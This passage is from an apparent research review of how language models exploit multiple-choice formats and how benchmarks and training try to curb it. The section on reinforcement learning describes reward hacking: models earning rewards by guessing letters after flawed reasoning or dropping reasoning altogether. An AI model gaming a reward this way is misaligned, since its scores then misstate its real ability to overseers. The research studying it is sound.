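Another approach is to look for a sign of elimination itself. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to pick either the correct options or the incorrect ones, and added a meaningless token to the end of each prompt. In the middle layers, that token's activations clearly differed between the two instructions, and swapping those activations between prompts changed some answers. But different instructions should produce different activations anyway. To detect unprompted elimination, researchers would have to show that the same difference appears under ordinary instructions and predicts how the model treats the options.

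### Looking for an answer before the options

A more direct test would be to look for the answer in the model's activations at the end of the stem. Those activations can't depend on the options that come later, so an answer found there must come from the stem or from the model's memory of the question. No published study seems to have done this with multiple-choice questions and then tracked the same answer as the model reads the options.

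*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that look for a model's final yes-or-no answer before it starts to reason, but the prompts already contain the two options, so the probes can't show whether the model forms an answer before seeing them.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, come closer because their questions appear to have had no option lists. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, 400 questions and told it to think step by step. For the 258 it answered correctly, they checked whether the answer was already the top word anywhere in the activations before the reasoning began. They used two ways of turning activations into words, so most of the results below are ranges.

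| Type of question | Correct answers | Right answer readable before reasoning | Plausible wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 80 | 89–92% | At most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 44 | 39–43% | At most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53–63% | At most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 5–7% | 16–20% |

When a small model was asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, "Canberra" was the top word at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia". So even a small model can often form an answer without options, at least when it only has to recall facts. It seems to need written steps for the ordering puzzles. An answer-first strategy is therefore plausible for many factual questions, but a model that must answer a puzzle with one letter may have no answer to compare with the options.

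Zahedi and colleagues did not test whether the model used these early answers. Another of their experiments shows that information can be readable at a token even though replacing it there rarely produces the corresponding answer. When Gemma worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last token of the prompt. Across similar questions about US cities, replacing the state at the city's name changed the answer to the new state's capital in 92% of cases, while replacing it at the last token did so in at most 8%.

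A readable answer may also be just a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the text of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning about puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so the problem doesn't always occur. But when a model goes through the options one by one, a probe could pick up the option it is about to name, and researchers could mistake that for a decision.

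The missing test would combine reading and patching. Researchers could take questions with one-word answers, put the options after the stem, and check whether the answer can be read from the model's activations before the options begin. They could then replace that answer with one of the distractors and see whether the option scores and the final letter change to match. If they do, the model was matching options to an answer it had already formed. If they don't, the model may be judging each option afresh, or the replacement may have missed the part of the activations that the model uses. Copying activations from a stem with a different answer would help distinguish these explanations, but it would also copy other information about that stem.

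Models that reason in writing would need a different version of the test, because their reasoning comes after the whole prompt and they can return to the options repeatedly. In Ok and Lee's experiments, putting the passage last lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly halved that drop, to 7.5. The score a model gives an option on first reading may therefore matter much less by the time it answers. To track the model's strategy, researchers would have to repeat the test throughout the reasoning and distinguish the answer the model will eventually give from the option it is about to mention.

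## Experiments that tell or train models to eliminate options

Telling a model to eliminate options shows what it can do when instructed, but not that it eliminates options when given an ordinary prompt. Training experiments address ordinary prompts more directly, because training can change what a model does without being told to.

### Masking weak options and choosing again

In *PoE* (short for "process of elimination"), Ma and Du (2023) had a model read each question twice. The model first scored each option by how likely it was to give that answer, and a program replaced every option that scored below average with a placeholder. The model then had to ignore the placeholders and choose among the remaining options.

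In one question, "wajey" is an invented word for things that glow, and the model must pick the sentence that best describes wajey grapes. The scores are penalties, so lower is better.

| Option | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to pick at night | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| The size of walnuts | 2.94 | Masked |
| Subtle hints of Muscat | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Full of worms | 4.66 | Masked |

The average penalty is 2.39, so the program masks the walnut and worm options. The model ranked Muscat, a type of grape, highest on the first pass, but on the second pass it correctly chose the grapes that are easy to pick at night.

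The model corrected its answer by rereading the question without the weak options. Removing those options couldn't have corrected it alone, because the best-scoring option is never below average. The model's first choice therefore always survives, and Muscat would still have had the highest of the first scores. The second prompt also included an instruction that the first one lacked, so some of the method's benefit may come from the wording.

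With FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, the method beat a single reading of all the options on five of eight tasks and did slightly worse on three. The largest gains were on logical deduction (from 39.8% to 53.6%) and on questions about unusual combinations of concepts, like the grapes (from 60.2% to 72.2%). On eight further tasks, it gained 7 to 19 points on the four that involved logical reasoning and lost 2 to 6 points on the four that relied on common sense or social understanding. But most of these tasks have very few questions. The 19-point gain is a difference of six questions out of 32, and each loss is about four questions at most.

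The pattern was less clear when Ma and Du had FLAN-T5-XL mask the options and ChatGPT make the final choice. The gain on logical deduction shrank to 0.4 points, and accuracy on the concept questions fell from 79.6% to 66.8%. ChatGPT was better than FLAN-T5-XL at the concept questions, so it probably lost points where FLAN-T5-XL had masked the right answer.

### Naming the wrong option

In that method, the model only has to rate the options, and a program does the eliminating. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, asked models to reject an option themselves. They took 500 questions from each of four science and common-sense benchmarks and kept only two options per question. One prompt asked for the correct option and another for the incorrect one. With two options, each answer implies the other, so a consistent model should do equally well on both. These are the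 results for GPT-3.5 with written reasoning:

| Benchmark | Picks the right option | Picks the wrong option when asked to | The two prompts agree | Repeating the first prompt gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 93.7% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Social IQa | 86.5% | 74.8% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
| ARC | 94.8% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 97.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 91.1% | 85.3% | 81.4% | 96.8% |

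GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points when it had to name the wrong option. The last column shows that random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. The Llama 2 and Falcon models were also worse at naming the wrong option on every benchmark.

Some of the smaller models seem to have responded as if the word "incorrect" were not in the prompt. Without written reasoning, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 picked the right ARC option 82% of the time, but when asked for the wrong option it picked correctly only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that repeated its answers from the first prompt would score 18% on the second. Llama's low score therefore reflects how it followed instructions more than how well it could judge the options.

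Larger models sometimes made a similar mistake. When asked which biomolecule has no carbon-nitrogen bond, the model correctly wrote that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, but then named "carbohydrate" as the incorrect answer. The task was also somewhat artificial because the solved examples in the prompt gave reasons against one option without discussing the other. Balepur and colleagues tried to avoid questions like 2 + 2 × 2, where it is hard to show that the answer isn't 4 without working out that it is 6.

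Mistakes also add up over repeated eliminations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, reasoning in writing, scored 78% on CommonsenseQA with all five options. When it first eliminated three options one at a time, the right answer survived in 76% of cases, compared with 40% for random elimination. In those cases, the model chose the right answer over the last distractor 87% of the time, so overall accuracy was 0.76 × 0.87 = 66%. Having fewer options made the final choice easier, but not by enough to make up for the right answers the model had eliminated.

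### Newer models

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA. In one condition, each model listed the options to eliminate. Its score on each question was the share of wrong options it eliminated, or zero if it eliminated the correct answer.

| Model | MMLU, choosing the answer | MMLU, eliminating wrong options |
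|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.3% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 93.4% |

A model that always eliminates everything except its usual answer will score the same by elimination as by choosing normally. A lower elimination score can mean that the model discards the key more often than it normally gets the question wrong, or that it leaves distractors in. GPT-5 cannot have done much of either, because its score of 92.5% means it discarded the key on at most 7.5% of questions, and it got 6.2% wrong when choosing normally. The 2023 weakness has therefore nearly disappeared in the strongest reasoning models, at least on MMLU, and the results for the two Qwen models suggest that reasoning partly explains this.

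Llama 3.1 70B had the worst result, scoring 75.4% when choosing an answer and 14.2% when eliminating options. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes this to reluctance to rule options out. But the model also scored almost zero when it had to assign a probability to each option, so it may have had trouble with unusual response formats rather than with elimination itself.

The study also checked whether models eliminated the same option they had chosen under the ordinary prompt. Within a model family, larger models and reasoning models tended to do this less often. The study ran each model on each test only once, though, so some of these cases could be ordinary variation between runs.

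Asking a model for incorrect options instead of correct ones can change which questions it gets right, even when its overall accuracy stays about the same. On part of MMLU, Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.5% when asked for correct options and 65.4% when asked for incorrect ones. The overlap they report implies that the model got about 18% of the questions right under only one of the two instructions. Some of these answers would probably have changed with any rewording of the prompt.

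Procedures that remove options still have mixed results. Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, tested one that finds a model's top two options. After the model chooses an answer, the program replaces that option with "none of the options" and asks again. If the model now picks "none of the options", its first answer stands. Otherwise, it makes a final choice between the two options it picked. Across seven benchmarks, the procedure raised the average accuracy of three small open models by 2 to 3 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

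They also retested a 2025 method called Exclusion of Thoughts, which removes the least likely options one at a time. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.6 points on two of the models and barely changed on the third. The largest losses were on algebra questions, where a model may do better by solving the problem without considering the options.

### How training could reward elimination

Models may also learn to eliminate options without being told to. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each question, a program rewards those with the correct final answer, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. On a multiple-choice question, the program checks only the letter.

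If a model solves half of a set of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, a fifth of its rewards come from guesses. Eliminating two distractors before each guess doubles its chance of a reward on the unsolved questions from 25% to 50%, and raises the share of rewards that come from guesses to a third. Training should therefore make elimination more common, especially on questions the model rarely solves, since a reliable solution already earns a reward every time.

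Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward spurious if the model picks the right letter after flawed reasoning. In their model, the probability that flawed reasoning still leads to the right letter is

(1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s*, which earlier meant the share solved, is now how strongly the model favours the right option despite its flawed reasoning. If λ is 0.5, *s* is 0.6 and there are four options, the probability is 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425. Using ten options instead lowers it to 0.35. Keeping four options but making the distractors tempting enough to cut *s* to 0.2 lowers it to 0.225. Weak distractors can therefore matter more than a short list. The formula doesn't cover all elimination, since a model can rule out every distractor by sound reasoning.

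There is some evidence that such rewards can change how models respond. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes medical models that learned to give a final answer without reasoning first. Adding penalties to the reward reduced the problem. However, an answer without reasoning could come from any strategy. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, suggests that rewarding only the final answer favours guessing and then checking the guess, but presents this as a conjecture that still needs a controlled training experiment.

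### Changing the number and strength of distractors

In controlled experiments, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, kept the stems and right answers, and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options. They trained models on one version and tested them on every version, using 1,413 questions held out of training.

| Model | Trained on | Tested with 2 options | Tested with 10 options |
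|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 options | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 options | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 options | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 options | 68.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No extra training | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 options | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 options | 83.8% | 67.9% |

Models generally did best when trained and tested with the same number of options. Training on a mixture of all five versions did almost as well as training on the best single version.

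The last three rows suggest that training on two options did little to improve the largest model's ability to solve the questions. Its score with two options rose by 4.3 points. If the whole gain came from solving more questions, the model must have solved about an additional 8.5% of the questions, since it would have guessed half of those correctly anyway. Its score with ten options should then have risen by nearly 8 points, but it rose by only 0.3. The results of training on ten options are more consistent with improved solving. The score with ten options rose by 5.3 points, which implies a gain of about 3 points with two options, and the actual gain was 1.9.

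But a bias towards A and B could have kept the larger model's ten-option score down. After training on two options, the two smaller models chose those letters too often on ten-option questions. If the larger model did the same, the bias may have cancelled out gains from learning to solve more questions.

Guo and colleagues measured the strength of a distractor by sampling eight answers to each question and calculating the share of wrong answers that chose it. They then trained models on two-option questions in which the distractor was the weakest, the strongest or a random one, and tested them on questions with ten options.

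| Distractor in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Avoiding the weakest distractors mattered much more than finding the strongest. Models trained with the weakest distractors soon got many questions right on every attempt, and their responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were skipping detailed reasoning. Their low scores probably also arose because this kind of training relies on differences in reward among responses to the same question, so a model learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

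### Refining the distractors

Guo and colleagues used these findings to build Iterative Distractor Curation. The program first discards distractors that the model being tested never chooses. A language model writes replacements, and the program keeps those that are chosen at least once. Once the list is full, the program tries to replace the weakest distractor with a stronger one. After seven rounds, it selects the version of the question with the most working distractors. If versions tie, it selects the one that the tested model answers correctly least often.

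A tempting distractor may also be a correct answer, so a separate check looks for options that mean the same as the key. In 5,000 medical questions, it caught 652 such candidates, including "Thiamine" as a distractor for "Vitamin B1".

They then trained two models on medical exam questions from MedQA and tested them on held-out MedQA questions and four other medical benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
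|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Refined distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are for training on refined distractors compared with no training. Compared with training on the original options, the gains are 1.7 and 2.5 points. The paper also reports averages over repeated runs, but those for training on the original options, 39.3% and 48.6%, nearly match the untrained models' scores above, so the repeated-run comparison may use the wrong baseline. On law questions, refined distractors led to scores 2.7 points higher than the original ones did, but the test set had only about 100 questions.

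Refined distractors made the rewards more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged a sample of responses, and people checked its verdicts. The rate of spurious rewards fell from 26.0% to 11.0% with refined distractors. In a separate comparison, it fell from 24.1% to 9.5% when the number of options rose from two to ten.

### Causes, and what they imply for commercial models

Because the stems and keys stayed the same, these experiments show that the options used in training affect what a model learns. They are weaker evidence about strategy, since Guo and colleagues did not count how often the trained models eliminated options or measure their exploitation gaps. Four of the five medical benchmarks were also multiple choice. On the fifth, which asks for short answers, Qwen scored 1.5 points higher when trained with refined distractors than with the original options, while Llama scored 0.2 points lower.

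On average, Qwen and Llama did no better on the four multiple-choice benchmarks after training with options than after training on the same questions without them. Qwen averaged 33.0% after either kind of training, and Llama averaged 42.4% after training with the original options and 43.5% after training without them. This counts against the idea that training with options always creates a useful option-first habit. The habit may be weak, or it may help only with distractors like those in the training questions. Measuring each trained model's exploitation gap on new questions would be a more direct test.

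It is even harder to say what happened in commercial models. Reasoning models tend to have larger exploitation gaps, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had rewarded them for using options. But they also write longer reasoning, which gives them more opportunity to compare and test options even if training never rewarded it. The result would also depend on how many multiple-choice questions the developer used and how good the distractors were, which many companies don't disclose. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to open-ended ones, while other teams trained on them directly.

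## Trials of repaired benchmarks and scoring methods

Benchmark designers can change the questions or the scoring so that the options help models less, though they can't control how developers train those models. Each repair they have tried prevents some uses of the options but not others, and most have side effects.

### More options and harder distractors

The most common repair is to add more answer options. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) expands MMLU's lists from four options to ten, drops trivial and faulty questions, and adds questions that need more reasoning. The extra options make blind guesses less likely to succeed and leave more distractors to eliminate. Scores were also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, varying by about 2% across 24 prompt styles, compared with 4–5% on MMLU.

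Raman and colleagues tested how well models could still answer from the options alone by hiding the question stems in both benchmarks. They applied the usual correction for guessing, so that on both benchmarks 0% means chance and 100% means a perfect score. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but the non-reasoning models still scored roughly 5–10%. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than non-reasoning models did on MMLU, which has four.

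On the common scale, a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options scored 0.34 on MMLU-Pro, up from 0.19 on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's longer option lists seem to contain more clues for a model trained to spot them, even if they are harder for most models to exploit without that training.

Language models wrote many of the distractors added in MMLU-Pro, and some are flawed. In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues estimated that 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions have implausible distractors, up from 7% in MMLU, and that 22% have more than one correct option, up from 10%. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change". The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. If models split evenly between two correct options on the additional 12% of questions, that alone could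 explain up to 6 of the 16 points.

MMMU-Pro applies a similar repair to questions with images by removing those that a text-only model could answer and adding options (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*). Eltahir and colleagues tested nine open vision-language models on the ten-option version. The models scored between 33% and 51% with the images. Without them, they scored between 22% and 33%, where chance is 10%, so they could still answer a fair number of questions from the text alone.

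### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues propose a repair that needs no new distractors. In a reading test, they merge five four-option questions about one passage into a single task with a pool of 20 options, and the model must assign one option to each question without using any twice. Random guessing gets all five right about once in 1,000 tries in the ordinary format and about once in 1.9 million with the pool.

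These are some of the results on QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles. In the last column, the pool is just as long, but correct answers to questions about other articles replace all the distractors.

| Model | Ordinary options | Pooled options | Pool with unrelated distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 91.3% |
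| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 76.1% |

Pooling lowered every model's accuracy, and the weakest models lost the most. Models did better with a long list of unrelated distractors than with the ordinary four options (last column), so the length of the prompt didn't cause the drop.

Part of the drop that Eltahir and colleagues call "elimination credit" is due to fewer lucky guesses. If Qwen2.5-7B solves some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score of 70.4% with four options implies that it solves 60.5%. Guessing among 20 options would give it 62.5%, so fewer lucky guesses would explain 8 of the 24 points. Models can also lose points by confusing one question with another. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost points mainly by choosing the answer to a different question about the same article, which doesn't necessarily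 mean that it had relied on elimination before.

The pool doesn't stop models from eliminating options either. Between 82% and 97% of a model's choices came from the four options originally written for that question, so models could mostly tell which options belonged together and then rule out the weak ones as usual.

The rankings changed little between the two formats on text benchmarks (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97) but changed more on image and video benchmarks (0.65 to 0.82). On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b fell behind Gemma 3 12B. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these results may not hold for models that use more reasoning to work through the pool.

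Pooling takes little effort, but it only works on benchmarks with several questions on each passage or topic. An option written for one question may also answer another, a problem that screening models flagged in 7.5% of the QuALITY questions.

### "None of the above"

Another repair is to stop guaranteeing that the correct answer is among the options. In the taxi question, "none of the above" could replace 15, leaving 12, 17 and 20. A model that computes 15 miles should then choose "none of the above", but one that picks the nearest match will choose 17 and lose the point.

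In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions they judged suitable, replacing the right answer with "none of the above". Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3 held up best, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) had also found large losses for most models, and suggests that models may choose the least incorrect option.

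Students have trouble with these questions too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average scores fell from 61% to 42%.

Some of the drop in models' accuracy may come from poor questions. For example, when "none of the above" replaces "a fetus" as the right answer to a question about a developing animal, "an embryo" becomes a defensible choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but people agreed with its classifications on only 72% of a sample.

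The loss was much smaller in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%). Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and notice that it's missing, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options. If so, scores on this test reflect strategy as well as ability, because an answer-first model should cope better when the correct option is missing.

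Models can also choose "none of the above" too often. Raman and colleagues made it the right answer to a quarter of their four-option questions. When the stem was hidden, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and non-reasoning models 30%. The reasoning models' written work suggests that they often treated the question as a possible trick. The change cut their lead over non-reasoning models on this test from 12.6 points to 5.3, so it still blocked some of the clues in the options.

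When models could see the stem, their more common error was choosing "none of the above" too rarely. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it 58% of the time when it was right and 6% of the time when it was wrong. Raman and colleagues also let reasoning models solve each question before showing them options that included "none of the above". Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower than they had when they saw the ordinary options from the start.

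The way a test offers "none" as an answer also affects how often models pick a wrong option. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to some QuALITY questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none". On average, the models still picked a wrong option 57% of the time when only the instructions allowed "none", and 38% of the time when "none of these" was one of the printed options.

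Training can make a model too ready to choose "none of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor, so the model had partly just learned to choose it more often. A benchmark that adds this option therefore measures how readily a model rejects the listed answers as well as how well it knows the subject.

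### Filtering out questions that a model can answer blind

Benchmark designers can drop questions that a model can answer without the stem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested this approach in 2026 on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for candidates to its appeal courts. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the civil code, so a reader who knows the code could choose it without seeing the stem.

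The filter showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times, in random orders and without the stem. It removed any question on which Haiku chose the key at least five times. Blind guessing would remove 2.7% of questions. Haiku chose the key 38.3% of the time overall, and it did so all eight times on 1,419 questions, while guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one.

After filtering, 8,128 questions remained. Haiku scored 20.4% on them without the stems, below the 25% expected by chance, because the filter had kept the questions on which Haiku tends to choose a distractor. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions, also without the stems.

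A model can beat 25% on such a test just by favouring a letter that is right more than 25% of the time, so the study corrected for position habits. It multiplied how often the model picked each letter by how often that letter was right, then added the results to get the score those habits alone would earn. Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was right on 29.0% of the questions. Its habits across all the letters would earn 28.7%. It scored 29.2%, so it gained almost nothing from the content of the options.

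| Model | Score without the stem | Expected from position habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Of 18 models not used in the filtering, only the top four in the table had an excess above about 3 points.

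The study checked the correction on 400 questions by moving the correct answer to each of the four positions. If a model ignores the content, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, because each equals how often it picks that position. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% with the correct answer at A to 65% at D, and the four totaled 143%. It strongly preferred the last position but also used the content of the options. GPT-5.6's accuracies totaled 201%, and it had little preference for any position.

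Memorization is a possible explanation, because the questions and answers have been public since July 2024. To test this, the study hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but without the stem, neither model did better on those questions than on others. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two models. The study did not run this check on GPT-5.6.

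The filter did find real clues. On a sample of the discarded questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% without the stem. But the filter found only the clues that Haiku could use. It also required about 96,000 model calls and removed a third of the questions. The study recommends filtering with several models from different companies, but did not test whether that would be enough for a stronger model released later.

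These results do not show that GPT-5.6 used the clues when it had the stem. It scored 95.8% with the stem on a sample of the remaining questions, so it had little need of them. The clue is also often knowledge of Ukrainian law, which the exam is supposed to test. But a high score without the stem raises doubt about whether the exam also tests the ability to apply that law to a particular question.

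### Rewritten distractors and options that refer to the stem

The same study tried replacing the distractors instead. If the original distractors were easy to spot because they sounded legally wrong, legally correct statements should be harder to rule out, so the new distractors were correct answers to other questions in the same field. On 197 questions, Sonnet's score without the stem fell from 38.6% to 16.8%.

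If the new distractors had only removed the clue, the score should have been near 25%. A score well below that means something in the options made Sonnet less likely to choose the key. The new distractors had been chosen for their similarity to the question, so they resembled one another and the key was the odd one out. Choosing distractors for their similarity to the key reversed the pattern instead of removing it.

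The study seems to overstate the problem when it calls the new version as exploitable as the old one because a test-taker could do the opposite of what Sonnet does. Someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The more practical worry is that the new distractors could mislead a model that is given the stem. Sonnet's accuracy with the stem fell from 79.2% to 74.6%, though with so few questions the drop could be due to chance.

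LEXam, a legal benchmark, had no such clues to begin with. Its four-option questions, from Swiss university exams, list several statements in the stem and offer options such as "i and iii", so the options themselves contain nothing for a model to recognise. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% without the stem, slightly below chance, and 64.2% and 80.8% respectively with it.

However, options like these still allow elimination once the model has the stem, and may even encourage it. A model that knows only that statement ii is false can discard every option that includes that statement.

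### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues argue for removing the options. In answer matching, the model writes a free-form answer to the stem, and a second model compares it with a reference, usually the original answer key. The second model can judge without solving the question, since it only has to decide whether two answers, such as "15 miles" and "the ride was fifteen miles long", mean the same thing. Because the tested model never sees the options, it can't use elimination, back-solving or nearest-match selection.

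To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used a measure of agreement called Scott's π:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is how often two graders agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how many answers they pass overall. A π of 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance is needed because, if a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that passes every answer will agree with the correct grades 70% of the time, though its π would be about −0.18.

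They first tested the methods by grading Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check free-form answers.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
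| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to a reference | 0.98 |

Even a very small model was nearly perfect when it had the reference. Judging options one at a time gave about the same average accuracy as answer matching (50% and 52%), but the two methods often passed the model on different questions.

The comparison is slightly biased against multiple choice, because the matching models graded the same free answers as the program, whereas the multiple-choice score came from a separate set of responses. Some disagreement would appear even if the model had answered the open-ended questions twice. But in 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model chose the correct option on a question it got wrong in free text, and random variation wouldn't be so one-sided.

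Questions with answers in words needed human grading, so two of the researchers graded four models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, often with the help of web searches. The best models that graded by comparing answers with a reference agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. Large models that graded without a reference did worse, mostly because they marked wrong answers as correct.

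Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and less with some matching models. The main expense was generating the tested models' responses, which were longer when the models were given options. With options, the models usually tried to solve the question first. If their answer wasn't listed, they started again or went through the options one by one.

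In one such case, Gemma 3 27B overlooked the word "total" in a question about an expanding gas and calculated an entropy change of about 2.88 joules per kelvin. That value wasn't among the options, so it chose the closest, 3.2. The correct answer was 0, the only option without a unit.

The method also changed the rankings. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they answered freely, while some open models, including WizardLM 2, dropped sharply. Switching between three matching models caused no significant changes, so the format probably matters more than the choice of matching model.

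A more serious drawback is the loss of questions whose stems are unclear without the options or allow several good answers. Both researchers considered only 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions specific enough and limited to one answer. For MMLU-Pro, a model first cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the researchers then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions, so science and mathematics make up a larger share of the remaining benchmark.

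Grader error is the other main objection. In Chen's GPQA study, five strong judges disagreed enough to change a result. Chandak and colleagues also let graders accept a response that included additional possible correct answers, so a model might gain by naming several candidates. They did not test whether models could exploit this, but they suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching. Answer matching also cannot correct a wrong answer key, like those in the atmospheric science problems.

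### Checking questions one by one

Benchmark designers could check the existing questions for flaws before changing the format. BenchMarker, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, uses language models to look for three kinds. It searches the web for copies of each question, tests for shortcuts by the method described earlier, and applies 19 question-writing rules that teachers have used for two decades. The rules require, for instance, a clear stem, plausible distractors and only one right answer.

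| Check | Agreement with human labels | Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies online | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors | 82% | 0.53 |

The figures are for the best single model on each check. They are accurate enough to estimate how common a flaw is in a benchmark, but many individual verdicts will be wrong. The web search's errors are mostly copies it missed.

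In the audit of 12 benchmarks, bad writing affected the results more than shortcuts did. Across ten models, average accuracy was 75% on questions that broke at least two writing rules and 83% on the rest. Dropping the badly written questions changed the ranking, while dropping those with shortcuts did not. Some models moved two places, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from third to first. Dropping the same number of questions at random had a smaller effect.

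These checks can't simply be turned into automatic repairs. When three language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to fix the errors BenchMarker had found, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. More than half of the rewritten questions also had a new error.

The rules don't suit every benchmark. Under one rule, "none of the above" is a flaw, so adding that option to make elimination harder would raise a benchmark's flaw count. Balepur and colleagues note that such rules may not apply when a benchmark is meant to test whether models can abstain.

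### What a benchmark report should state

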